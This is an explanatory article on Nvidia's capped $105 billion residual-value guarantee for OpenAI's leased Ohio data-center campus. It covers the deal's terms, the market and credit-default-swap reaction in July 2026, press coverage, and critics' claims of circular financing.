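# Nvidia's Guarantee of OpenAI's Ohio Data-Center Lease and the Dispute over Circular Financing

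## The Ohio campus and why OpenAI needed a guarantor

On 26 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could lease a data center campus in southern Ohio. Nvidia's own chips were to fill the buildings. Critics called the plan circular financing, in which a supplier's money or credit helps a customer pay for the supplier's own products. Nvidia never signed that guarantee. On 17 August, it signed a smaller set of guarantees that cover only about half of the campus and cap its total liability at $105 billion.

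Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's lease, promising to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI misses its payments or becomes insolvent. The guarantee is a contingent liability, meaning that Nvidia will owe money only if one of those events happens. Nvidia pays nothing at signing and may never have to pay. Press accounts often blur this. Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO*, for instance, describes Nvidia as committing $105 billion "in financing", which sounds like a loan. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* is more careful and treats the figure as the most Nvidia could have to pay.

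### Landlord, tenant, guarantor, lenders

The landlord is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It will build, own and operate the data center, though it has never run one. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), the company started in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought a firm that builds and operates data centers. In June 2026 its operating assets were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $138.7 million, while its backlog of future business was $439 billion, nearly all of it from data centers that are unbuilt or under construction.

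OpenAI is the tenant, on a 20-year lease. OpenAI (2026) says it will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, using revenue and money from investors. It also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank were together investing $1 billion in the company. Half of that came from OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, which also describes OpenAI's warrants (rights to acquire shares on preset terms). SB Energy, in turn, has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028.

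Nvidia is the guarantor of OpenAI's lease, will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment to the campus, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

Nvidia signed its guarantee before anyone had arranged the loans it is meant to support. As of August, no lenders had been named. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, cite people with knowledge of the talks who said the financing structure was still undefined. Equity would come first, possibly from a stock market listing of SB Energy and from SoftBank directly. Debt would follow, probably as project loans and perhaps as bonds.

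### The site, and why it has two sizes

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus lies near Piketon in Pike County, on and around the old Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the US government used to enrich uranium. Part of the land is private and part federal. A county document projects up to 17 data center buildings (Pike County, 2026).

News reports put the campus at 10 gigawatts in July and 8 in August, but both figures describe the same place. (One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 American homes.) The larger figure appeared first, in March 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced that SoftBank and SB Energy planned 10 gigawatts of new power generation, at least 9.2 of it from natural gas, for 10 gigawatts of data centers. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) likewise described a complex that could draw 10 gigawatts. The August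 announcements count IT gigawatts, meaning power that reaches the computers. According to NVIDIA (2026), at least 10 gigawatts of generation "results in" 8 IT gigawatts. Cooling, losses in converting the power and spare capacity for when a turbine is down could plausibly account for the difference.

The signed guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to extend its support to the other 3.75. If the proposed $250 billion guarantee was for the whole campus, as the July reports implied, covering less of the campus accounts for roughly four fifths of the drop to $105 billion. The proposal came to about $31 billion per IT gigawatt, and at that rate a guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts would total about $133 billion. The signed guarantee comes to about $25 billion per IT gigawatt, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because what Nvidia promised also changed between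 July and August.

OpenAI expects the campus's first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the end of the buildout in 2032, all subject to permits, environmental reviews and financing. The first 800 megawatts should rely largely on the existing network of AEP Ohio, the regional utility. Further capacity will require new power plants and new transmission, including roughly 50 miles of very high-voltage line, according to Data Center Frontier. The gas plants alone should cost about $33 billion, and so far only a first project of up to about 2 gigawatts is seeking permits. SB Energy does not expect to own or operate the plants. Latitude Media found in the company's share-sale filing that a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and that they had no financing or construction contracts when it was filed. The US government is to own them.

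Nvidia's guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers enter service between 2028 and 2030, according to *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay by chief executive Jensen Huang explaining the company's reasoning.

### Borrowing on Nvidia's credit

A developer has to buy land, order transformers and put up buildings long before anyone can install chips. SB Energy will need to borrow for this, and it has no data center income to borrow against, so a lender would be relying on 20 years of rent from OpenAI.

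OpenAI had no investment-grade rating in July 2026, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Lenders can treat default as unlikely when a borrower has such a rating. NVIDIA says the leading AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit can support. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that lenders can value land, building shells and grid connections over 30 years with some confidence, but that the tenant is harder to assess.

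A hypothetical example shows how a guarantor affects the cost of borrowing. A developer wants to borrow $10 billion to construct a building for a single tenant. Lenders can earn 5 percent a year from borrowers they consider safe. They think this tenant has a 4 percent chance of failing in any given year, and that they will lose half their money if it does. So they expect to lose 4 percent × 50 percent = 2 percent of the loan each year. To earn about as much as they would on a safe loan, they have to charge around 7 percent, or $700 million a year.

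Now a rich company promises to cover the lenders' losses. The lenders lose money only if the tenant and the guarantor both fail, which they consider too unlikely to charge for. The interest rate falls to 5 percent, and annual interest falls to $500 million. The developer saves $200 million a year, or $4 billion over 20 years if it repays the principal only at the end. It can pass some of that on to the tenant as lower rent.

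The guarantor bears the cost of that saving. Each year it faces a 4 percent chance of having to pay out $5 billion, an expected cost of $200 million, which is exactly the amount the lenders stopped charging. A guarantor that takes this on without a matching fee presumably wants something else, and at PORTS-Pike Nvidia gets a campus that will hold no other company's AI chips.

Unlike the guarantee in the example, Nvidia's is partial and capped, so lenders will keep some of the risk and charge for it. The example also assumes that the guarantor stays financially strong when the tenant fails, which is a strong assumption when the tenant is one of the guarantor's biggest customers.

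A guarantor can also affect how much a developer can borrow. Many insurers and pension funds hold little or no debt below investment grade, so a developer whose tenant has weak credit loses access to some of the largest sources of long-term money. Kotak Neo reported that Rich Hossfeld, co-chief executive of SB Energy, said Nvidia's participation could help SB Energy get investment-grade financing.

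### Ways for a supplier to back a customer

In vendor financing, a seller lends to its buyers or guarantees their debts so that they can buy its products. Car makers routinely do this through their finance arms. Circular financing is a broader term that also covers a supplier buying shares in its customer. People usually use it to suggest that some of the supplier's sales exist only because the supplier paid for them.

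Huang denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing. His answer in the essay is "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That explains where the cash comes from, but the term usually covers credit as well as cash, and Nvidia is plainly lending its credit. The deal does differ from a chip loan, because the signed guarantee is for land, power and shell (the site, its electricity supply and the empty buildings), and OpenAI still has to find the money for the chips. The proposed guarantee also left out the chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed estimates that the chips could take the cost of the project above $500 billion, along with a Journal report that Nvidia was separately weighing financing for $350 billion of chip purchases.

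A supplier can support a customer through several legal arrangements, which expose it to different losses. If it takes an equity stake, it pays for shares upfront, the customer never has to repay the money, and the supplier gains or loses with the value of the shares. If it makes a loan, it also provides the cash upfront, but the customer must repay it with interest, and the supplier loses money if the customer cannot pay.

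A lease guarantee costs a supplier nothing at the start, but it commits the supplier to paying the landlord the rent if the tenant doesn't. Suppose a tenant agrees to pay $1 billion a year for 20 years and goes bankrupt after the fifth year. The supplier may have to cover the remaining $15 billion, less whatever a new tenant pays.

A residual value guarantee is a promise that a building will be worth at least a set amount. If a supplier guarantees $9 billion, the tenant fails, and the landlord recovers only $7 billion from a new tenant or buyer, the supplier pays the missing $2 billion. It pays nothing if the landlord recovers $9 billion or more. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares this to a car lease, which also depends on what the car will be worth when the driver returns it. The guarantor's loss depends heavily on demand for the building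 when the tenant fails.

The signed guarantee is a residual value guarantee, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays out. Dina summarizes the arrangement as Nvidia backing the buildings and not the rent, but Nvidia's own description includes "defined portions of lease and power payments" alongside a commitment on residual value. According to Constantin, the proposed guarantee would have applied to the lease and the construction debt.

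### What Nvidia had offered OpenAI before

The Ohio guarantee was Nvidia's third form of backing for OpenAI in less than a year, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure. Letters of intent are generally not binding, and by February 2026 Huang was describing the $100 billion as "never a commitment".

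Nvidia then took an equity stake in OpenAI in 2026, investing $30 billion in a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. That stake is roughly 3.5 percent if the valuation includes the new money. Some of Nvidia's investment was likely to return to it as revenue. According to The News International, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company spends the funds it raises mainly on Nvidia's processors.

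This history is a reason to be cautious about any headline figure for an Nvidia–OpenAI deal. The $100 billion figure from 2025 fell to $30 billion, the $250 billion figure from July 2026 fell to $105 billion, and both deals changed form. The $105 billion, however, appears in a signed contract.

Nvidia had also guaranteed leases for other partners. The State of AI, relying on a Tom's Hardware report of Nvidia's accounts, puts the company's maximum exposure on all such guarantees before the Ohio deal at $3.5 billion, with $712 million in escrow against it. The cap on the signed Ohio guarantee is 30 times that exposure.

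### Events from July to December 2026

- 26 July: The Wall Street Journal reports the proposed guarantee of about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fall when trading resumes.
- 10 August: Nvidia announces partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion of other investors' money for AI infrastructure. The partnerships still depend on final agreements, as NVIDIA noted in its later results. They are separate from the Ohio deal.
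- 14 August: The Journal reports that Nvidia has cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Two days later a briefing listed beside The Information's *Nvidia Juggles Mixed Messages on Chip Longevity* puts it at roughly $100 billion.
- 17 August: Nvidia signs the guarantee and discloses the $105 billion cap in a filing with the US securities regulator. The companies announce OpenAI's 20-year lease and Nvidia's $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy on the same day.
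- 26 August: Nvidia reports quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106 percent on the year, and lists the Ohio campus among its highlights. Its quarterly filing includes the text of the guarantee as an exhibit, with the tenant's name blacked out, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes.
- 1 September: SB Energy files to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The filing gives the same $105 billion cap for the same 4.25 gigawatts, SiliconANGLE reported, and it warns investors that the Ohio campus is not yet under construction and may never be finished.
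- 18 November: Pike County publishes proposed terms for the campus, among them a 15-year property tax exemption for each building in return for payments of up to $1.5 billion, and asks for public comment. The county has no final agreement with SB Energy at this point. By early December no change to the signed guarantee has become public, and neither has any decision by Nvidia to take up its option on the remaining 3.75 IT gigawatts.

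## How markets and the press reacted in July 2026

The Journal published its report on a Sunday, so investors could not trade on it until Monday morning. The paper said Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion to cover OpenAI's lease and the construction debt, and in separate talks to help OpenAI finance up to $350 billion of chips.

The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia, OpenAI and the US Commerce Department did not respond to questions, according to GDN Online's *Nvidia may offer $250bn to OpenAI for data centre*, which draws on Reuters. Nvidia and OpenAI still had no immediate comment on Monday, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Investors were therefore trading on figures that neither company had confirmed or denied, and Quartz (2026)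 noted that the deal could still fall apart.

eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026) also noted that nobody had disclosed how long the guarantee would last, what would trigger a payment, what Nvidia would earn for providing it or the most it could lose. eWeek warned readers not to add the two sums and call the result a $600 billion investment. The warning was sound because the guarantee would be only a contingent liability.

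Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each recently approached Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who was helping to decide which company would get the campus's electricity, according to GovCon Wire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*. Approaching Lutnick falls far short of signing a 20-year lease, but it suggests that OpenAI was not the only possible tenant.

Nvidia's possible involvement had been public for almost seven weeks, since 9 June, when Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026) described talks over the Ohio lease, which Nvidia might back financially. The main news in July was the size of that backing.

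### Monday 27 July in numbers

Nvidia's shares closed at $206.84 on the Friday before the report. Axios reported that they had fallen 4.5 percent by late Monday morning. They closed that day at $196.51, down 4.99 percent, according to Financial News' *Nasdaq Falls for Fourth Straight Day as Semiconductors Struggle* (2026).

The $10.33 fall in Nvidia's share price cut its market value by about $250 billion. That estimate assumes about 24.2 billion shares, based on MarketBeat's valuation of $4.72 trillion at $195.04 a share.

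Nvidia also lost its place as the world's most valuable company to Apple, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched*. CTech (2026) reported that Apple's shares had gained 16 percent since the start of July and 24 percent since the start of the year, compared with 4 percent for Nvidia for the year.

The loss in market value matched the size of the proposed guarantee by coincidence. The guarantee alone would cost shareholders $250 billion only if Nvidia were nearly certain to pay the whole amount, almost at once, and earned nothing from the chips it sold to the campus, which no one was forecasting. If the report caused the whole fall, investors must have been reassessing something larger, such as how many of Nvidia's future sales depend on customers that need its help to pay.

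The price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default also jumped on Monday. Five-year credit default swaps (CDS), the contracts that provide this insurance, rose by as much as 14 basis points to a record 82, according to ICE Data Services figures that Bloomberg published. Each basis point is a hundredth of a percent of the insured debt per year, so insuring $10 million of debt cost about $82,000 a year at the peak, up from about $68,000 before the jump.

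Those prices imply a rough chance of default. Traders conventionally assume that lenders recover about 40 percent of their money after a default, so the insurer loses the other 60 percent. A premium of 82 basis points therefore corresponds to a default risk of about 1.4 percent a year (0.82 ÷ 0.6), and 68 basis points to about 1.1 percent. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for their average losses.

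Judging by the price of its credit-default swaps, traders still considered a default by Nvidia unlikely. Five-year swaps on Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, had recently reached 212 basis points, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's peak. Nvidia's peak was a record only for the period since November 2025, when its swaps began trading actively.

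The price of Nvidia's credit default swaps (CDS) is arguably a better gauge of the guarantee's risk than the share price. Shareholders stood to gain from years of chip sales to the campus, which could outweigh the risk. Nvidia's bondholders would see little of that profit, but they would have to compete for the company's cash if OpenAI defaulted.

Even so, most of July's rise in the CDS price came before the Journal's report. The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market* puts the price at around 40 basis points at the start of the month, so it must have risen by about 28 points before 27 July, twice as much as on the record day. Credit investors were already nervous about AI borrowing. Axios linked Oracle's record to cheap, open Chinese models, which could make renting out computing power less profitable.

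### Did the report cause the fall?

The timing fits, but investors had several other Nvidia deals to consider that morning. Late on Friday, Nvidia had announced an initiative with SK Group, the parent of memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and a $1 billion investment in the South Korean internet company Naver. On Monday it announced a partnership, reportedly worth $5 billion, with Safe Superintelligence, the AI lab co-founded by Ilya Sutskever.

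The SK deal was by far the largest of these. Nvidia valued it at more than $500 billion, which Huang said includes Nvidia's purchases of memory chips and SK's purchases of Nvidia supercomputers. A Chinese account by 鲍 (Bao), *市场“用脚投票”！给OpenAI担保2500亿美元，英伟达市值应声蒸发2500亿美元*, instead describes a $50 billion supply agreement with SK Hynix. Bao may have counted only part of the deal or misplaced a decimal point.

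A large supply deal would not normally push a company's shares down, but this one could have added to the worry about circular financing. At midday on Monday, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) called the Safe Superintelligence partnership the day's "clearest catalyst" and noted a debate over how much of Nvidia's future demand depended on financing. It did not mention the Ohio report. An investor worried about circular financing had at least two reasons to sell, and the effect of each cannot be determined from the share price.

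Financial News blamed a different event for the trouble in chip stocks. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory-chip maker, had listed its shares, which surged by nearly 500 percent. That could explain a fall in the shares of its competitors. It is a weaker explanation for Nvidia, which buys memory chips and might benefit from another supplier. Financial News gives these closing moves for the day:

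| Company or index | Change on 27 July |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix (US-traded shares) | −7.47% |
| AMD | −5.17% |
| Nvidia | −4.99% |
| Micron | −2.25% |
| iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund of chip stocks | −2.05% |
| Amazon | −0.31% |
| S&P 500 | +0.02% |
| Broadcom | +0.34% |
| Apple | +1.17% |
| Microsoft | +1.94% |
| Alphabet | +2.13% |

Micron competes directly with CXMT, yet it fell less than half as much as Nvidia. AMD's fall is harder to interpret because either the Journal's report or a general retreat from AI chips could explain it. AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips and counts OpenAI among its prospective customers, so a deal that filled a huge OpenAI campus with Nvidia chips would be bad for AMD too.

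Wider economic worries explain much less. A scare about interest rates or technology earnings should have hurt other stocks as well as chip makers, but on Monday the S&P 500 was flat and Microsoft rose, two days before it was due to publish its results. Government bond yields also fell that day, although they had climbed sharply over the previous week and the ten-year yield after inflation was at its highest since 2023. The Federal Reserve was to announce its interest-rate decision on Wednesday, and markets put the chance of an increase at about 35 percent, according to Bao.

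Nvidia fell about 3 percentage points more than the chip fund, a gap worth around $150 billion of market value. This gap is a rough measure of how much of the fall was specific to Nvidia. It probably understates the effect of Nvidia's own news, because the fund holds Nvidia shares and the report may have hurt other chip makers. But it also includes any reaction to the SK and Safe Superintelligence deals.

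The Journal's report was probably the main reason Nvidia fell further than the rest of the sector. Morningstar's *Nvidia* similarly said the shares fell "presumably on the news". The evidence does not support blaming the Journal's report for the whole $250 billion loss.

The fall was also not exceptional for Nvidia. Daily prices from StatMuse (2026) show a larger drop of 6.2 percent on 5 June. The shares also fell 3.7 percent on 10 June, the day after Reuters relayed the first report of Nvidia's possible backing for the Ohio lease, though the prices do not show that the report caused the drop. By 15 June, the shares were above their level before the 10 June drop.

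### What Goldman Sachs's clients were asking

John Flood, a senior trader at Goldman Sachs, wrote a note about the questions reaching the bank's trading desk on Monday. By Bao's account, clients kept asking where the leading AI companies would get the more than $1.5 trillion they had committed to spend but did not yet have.

Flood reported that several traders were uneasy about Nvidia's proposed guarantee, and that $250 billion was a very large amount to guarantee even for a company with Nvidia's cash flow. Investors had rewarded companies for years for spending more on AI, and Flood thought they were beginning to push back. He advised watching the credit market for signs of this.

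Investors did not rush to sell, however. Goldman's figures showed hedge funds trimming their holdings of individual companies, while most long-term investors did nothing. Hedge funds that bet on some stocks and against others had lost 4.5 percent in July but were still up about 13 percent for the year.

Flood expected individual stocks to remain volatile but thought the main indexes could still rise, because company earnings looked strong and the Federal Reserve seemed unlikely to raise rates that week or in September. His bigger worry was a further rise in bond yields. According to Goldman, stocks tend to struggle when the ten-year yield rises by about half a percentage point within a month.

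A note like this is good evidence of what large investors were worried about that day, but weaker evidence of why Nvidia's shares fell, since clients can ask about a story without selling because of it.

### The next two weeks

Nvidia's shares kept falling until Wednesday 29 July, when they touched $191.13, their lowest since June, according to Trading Economics' *Nvidia Stock Price Hits 4-week Low* (2026). They then recovered to about $200.70 by the end of July, up 0.3 percent for the month, based on the returns listed in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) — Price History* (2026).

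Meta and Microsoft were due to report earnings after trading closed on Wednesday, and Apple and Amazon on Thursday. Large technology companies reported strong results, and on Monday 3 August the S&P 500 rose 1.5 percent, with six of the seven largest technology companies making solid gains. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for that day attributed the gains to momentum from those earnings and easing geopolitical tensions.

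By 14 August, Nvidia's shares were at about $225, roughly 9 percent above their price before the Journal's earlier report. The Journal reported a smaller guarantee that day, but this probably did not cause most of the recovery. The shares had already regained almost $10 from their low by the end of July, when $250 billion was still the only figure made public.

The CDS price took longer to ease. The Next Web dates the decline to the week of 10 August, when Nvidia announced its plan to raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Huang said Nvidia would cap its own support at 25 percent on certain deals.

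The Next Web credits this explanation with calming the credit market, which is plausible, though the rally in technology shares had probably already helped. Huang's assurances reduced the fear that the company would finance the whole AI industry, but they did not limit what Nvidia might owe on OpenAI's lease.

### Alarm, caution and indifference in the press

Most of the coverage relied on the Journal's unnamed sources and Bloomberg's CDS figures, so the dozens of articles repeating this reporting do not independently confirm it. The outlets differed mainly in how they interpreted it.

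A restrained account based on Reuters set out the terms, noted that OpenAI was unprofitable, and placed the talks within a wider move by technology companies to borrow for AI, with spending set to exceed $700 billion in 2026. It said OpenAI wanted more control over its computing infrastructure and Nvidia wanted to secure years of demand for its chips. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg grouped the Ohio talks with the SK deal as part of a pattern worth more than $750 billion.

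The business press was divided. Quartz covered only the terms of the deal and the politics of the site. Axios led with circular financing and the danger to the wider financial system, and described the arrangement as "you buy from me, I invest in you". That phrase fits Nvidia's stake in OpenAI better than it fits a guarantee, but Axios's main point, that trouble at one company would hurt both, applies at least as well to a guarantee.

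Coverage in technology outlets varied more. Constantin called the proposal the largest financial guarantee ever discussed between two private companies, and quoted the investor Michael Burry, who was betting against Nvidia's shares. The Next Web exaggerated in a headline about the credit market, which said that Nvidia had "announced" $750 billion of deals. A third of that was the proposed guarantee, which Nvidia had not acknowledged. Lilly (2026), in *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center*, described the plan to computer-hardware enthusiasts simply as a huge construction project that Nvidia might support. GovCon Wire, which covers government contracting, focused mainly on the federal land and who would get the power.

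Bao's article had perhaps the most dramatic framing. Its headline put the $250 billion guarantee next to the $250 billion loss in market value, as if one had caused the other. The article added the guarantee to the possible chip financing to reach $600 billion of support, a calculation that eWeek had warned against. It also reported that many people saw the deal as a sign that circular financing was nearing its peak.

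Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, called the proposed guarantee both a sign of demand and "a reminder of funding strain in the AI buildout." Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said that Nvidia's partnerships strengthened confidence in long-term AI construction but that investors remained concerned about circular financing.

Morningstar was the least worried. Its analysts kept their estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $280 a share, about 42 percent above Monday's close, and said the report was no sign that demand for AI was "a mirage". They argued that AI use was growing exponentially and that companies renting out AI computing seemed short of capacity. They also saw the proposal as consistent with Nvidia's existing strategy, since they understood that Nvidia already backed smaller data center companies such as Sharon AI and Firmus in return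 for a share of their revenue.

The comparison with those smaller deals is only partly reassuring. The proposed $250 billion guarantee was about 70 times as large as Nvidia's maximum exposure on all its earlier lease guarantees, which was $3.5 billion. A company can absorb a few losses on small customers much more easily than a loss of that size on one tenant. Morningstar's evidence of strong demand also does not show whether OpenAI will earn enough to pay its rent for 20 years.

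## The critics' case

Critics of the Ohio deal argue that Nvidia is using its own credit to sell chips to a customer that could not otherwise afford them, and that investors value those sales as if the customer had needed no help. Most critics make only part of this argument, often in a social media post. Put together, it has five steps:

1. OpenAI could not get the Ohio lease on its own credit.
2. Without the lease, OpenAI would not buy the chips that are to fill the campus.
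3. Some of the demand Nvidia reports therefore depends on Nvidia's own credit.
4. Investors who value that demand like any other are paying too much for Nvidia's shares.
5. Nvidia's shareholders now carry much of the risk that OpenAI fails, and Nvidia's sales figures do not show it.

### The critics and their interests

Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crash, is the best-known critic. He is short Nvidia, so he profits if its shares fall. He responded to the July report with "around and around we go", which Constantin quoted. On 29 July he blamed the rising price of insuring Nvidia's debt on "overreaching" that had pushed circular spending "to biblical proportions", according to cnyes' *Michael Burry警告稱,輝達的「過度擴張」正將循環支出推高至「史無前例的規模」,與此同時信用違約互換激增*. When Nvidia's August filing set out the signed guarantee, he wrote "Whistling past the graveyard". By then he had also hedged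 by buying call options, which gain value if Nvidia's shares rise, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee as 'Circular Financing'* (2026).

Burry's bet against Nvidia is about more than the Ohio deal. He said he chose Nvidia because it is "simply the purest play" on AI, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Bets Against Nvidia*. His longer writing is more careful than his posts. In *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, Burry (2026) accepted that demand for Nvidia's chips is strong, but objected that it comes from a small group of buyers and that a temporary phase of training and benchmarking AI models is distorting their orders.

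*AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) describes Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, as among the first to call AI a bubble, so he has a reputation at stake. His newsletter article *The OpenAI Bubble* predates the Ohio report but supplies much of the background. OpenAI's commitments account for $748 billion of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract but have not yet earned. OpenAI plans to spend at least $50 billion on computing this year, and Zitron argues that it can do so only because investors agreed to put in $122 billion. On this view, the order books of several large companies depend on OpenAI's next funding round.

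Zitron also estimates that OpenAI accounts for more than half of the world's spending on AI computing. This estimate can be true only of computing that AI companies rent from others. The pseudonymous blogger theboringfinanceguy writes in *One Dollar, Three Income Statements* that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone plan about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on chips.

Before the Ohio deal, Jim Chanos, a short seller who predicted the fall of Enron, told Yahoo Finance that Nvidia was "putting money into money-losing companies" so that they would order its chips, according to *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*.

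Other critics got the facts wrong. The economist Steve Hanke declared an AI bubble on 27 July because Nvidia had "announced" investments of $500 billion in SK Hynix and $250 billion in OpenAI. The first figure was for the two-way supply deal with SK Group and the second was for the proposed guarantee, so neither was an investment.

Two journalistic accounts make the case better than the short sellers do. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, compared Nvidia to a parent who cosigns a child's first lease and then to AIG, the insurer that guaranteed risky mortgage debt before 2008. She left open whether Nvidia can bear the risk. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) argues that the dispute was always about whose credit would persuade lenders to finance the building, not who would pay the rent.

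### One chip order, two kinds of support

The usual example of circular financing is an equity stake. Theboringfinanceguy traces one dollar of the $30 billion that Nvidia invested in OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI owes Oracle more than $300 billion for cloud computing, and Oracle buys Nvidia chips to provide it. The same dollar counts as funding for OpenAI, then revenue for Oracle, then revenue for Nvidia.

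As a simplified example of how a guarantee differs, suppose OpenAI buys $100 of chips that cost Nvidia $25 to make, about the ratio of costs to sales in Nvidia's July quarter.

With an equity stake, Nvidia first pays OpenAI $100 for shares, and OpenAI spends all of it on the chips. With a guarantee, Nvidia promises that the building for the chips will be worth at least $60. A lender pays for the building, and OpenAI pays for the chips with money from its customers or from other investors. (The signed guarantee's $105 billion cap is about 60 percent of the $150 billion to $200 billion that Huang expects from each generation of chips at the site.)

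| | Equity stake | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's payment at the start | −$100 | $0 |
| OpenAI's payment for the chips | +$100 | +$100 |
| Cost of making the chips | −$25 | −$25 |
| Nvidia's cash after the sale | −$25 | +$75 |
| What else Nvidia has | $100 of OpenAI shares | A contingent liability of up to $60 |
| Nvidia's cash if OpenAI then fails and the building fetches $20 | −$25 | +$35 |

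With the equity stake, Nvidia has in effect swapped chips that cost it $25 for OpenAI shares, but it still reports $100 of revenue and $75 of gross profit. If the shares become worthless, the loss comes later and does not reduce the revenue already reported.

With the guarantee, the $100 is new money for Nvidia. If OpenAI paid for the chips before failing, Nvidia would end up $15 ahead even if it had to pay the full $60 and the building turned out to be worth nothing. If OpenAI failed after the building opened but before buying any chips, Nvidia could lose $60 without having sold anything.

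OpenAI may pay for chips for the Ohio data center partly with the money Nvidia invested in it, or with the separate chip financing that the Journal reported in July. Nobody could then tell which of OpenAI's dollars had come from Nvidia.

The better critics of the Ohio deal object that Nvidia's credit can make purchases from Nvidia possible, even though a guarantee alone is not "circular" in the sense that Nvidia's cash comes back to it as revenue. Their case depends on how many of those sales would have happened without the guarantee.

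### Could OpenAI have managed without Nvidia?

Nvidia largely concedes that OpenAI's own credit was too weak, most clearly in the term of the signed guarantee that ends Nvidia's obligation if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI concludes that the guarantee is a substitute for a rating. Lenders might hesitate because OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts that theboringfinanceguy cites.

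Still, "could not get the lease" is probably too strong. According to Axios, the Journal reported in July that Nvidia's backing would help the developer borrow on better terms, so the developer may have been able to borrow without it on worse ones. Fortune (2025) reported in September that startups financing data centers had often paid interest as high as 15 percent, compared with 6 to 9 percent for a large, established company. On $100 billion of debt, the difference between 15 and 8 percent is $7 billion a year, more than half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. With costs that high, OpenAI would probably have leased a smaller campus or waited.

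OpenAI got its large Oracle contract without an investment-grade rating. But Oracle borrows on its own credit to build the capacity, so Oracle's lenders are also relying on a company other than OpenAI.

It is harder to show that OpenAI would not have bought the chips without this lease. If Nvidia had refused, another chip maker might have guaranteed the lease instead. According to Hoffman, Broadcom had backed Anthropic's borrowing in a similar way a few weeks before the July report. OpenAI has about $350 billion of custom chips on order from Broadcom.

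To win OpenAI's business, AMD had already granted it the right in October 2025 to buy 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each as OpenAI installs AMD chips. On 1 July 2026 a 6.9 percent fall cost AMD about $65 billion of market value, implying that it had been worth roughly $940 billion. A tenth of that is $94 billion, not far below the $105 billion cap on Nvidia's signed guarantee. Nvidia may well have the cheaper arrangement, because it pays only if its deal fails, whereas AMD gives up the shares if its deal succeeds.

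It is less certain that either rival could have persuaded lenders to accept a guarantee of this size. If one could have, the campus would have used that rival's chips, and OpenAI would have bought about as much computing power. In that case, Nvidia's guarantee won it the order but did not create the demand for computing, which weakens the claim that suppliers are inventing demand for AI. This point does not help Nvidia's shareholders much, because the sale still depended on the guarantee.

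Another tenant might also have taken the site, since Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all shown interest in it. Anthropic already rents data centers from SpaceX that contain about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Microsoft's cloud runs on Nvidia hardware, so Nvidia might have sold chips for the Ohio site without guaranteeing the lease. Google would have been a worse tenant for Nvidia because it has its own AI chips.

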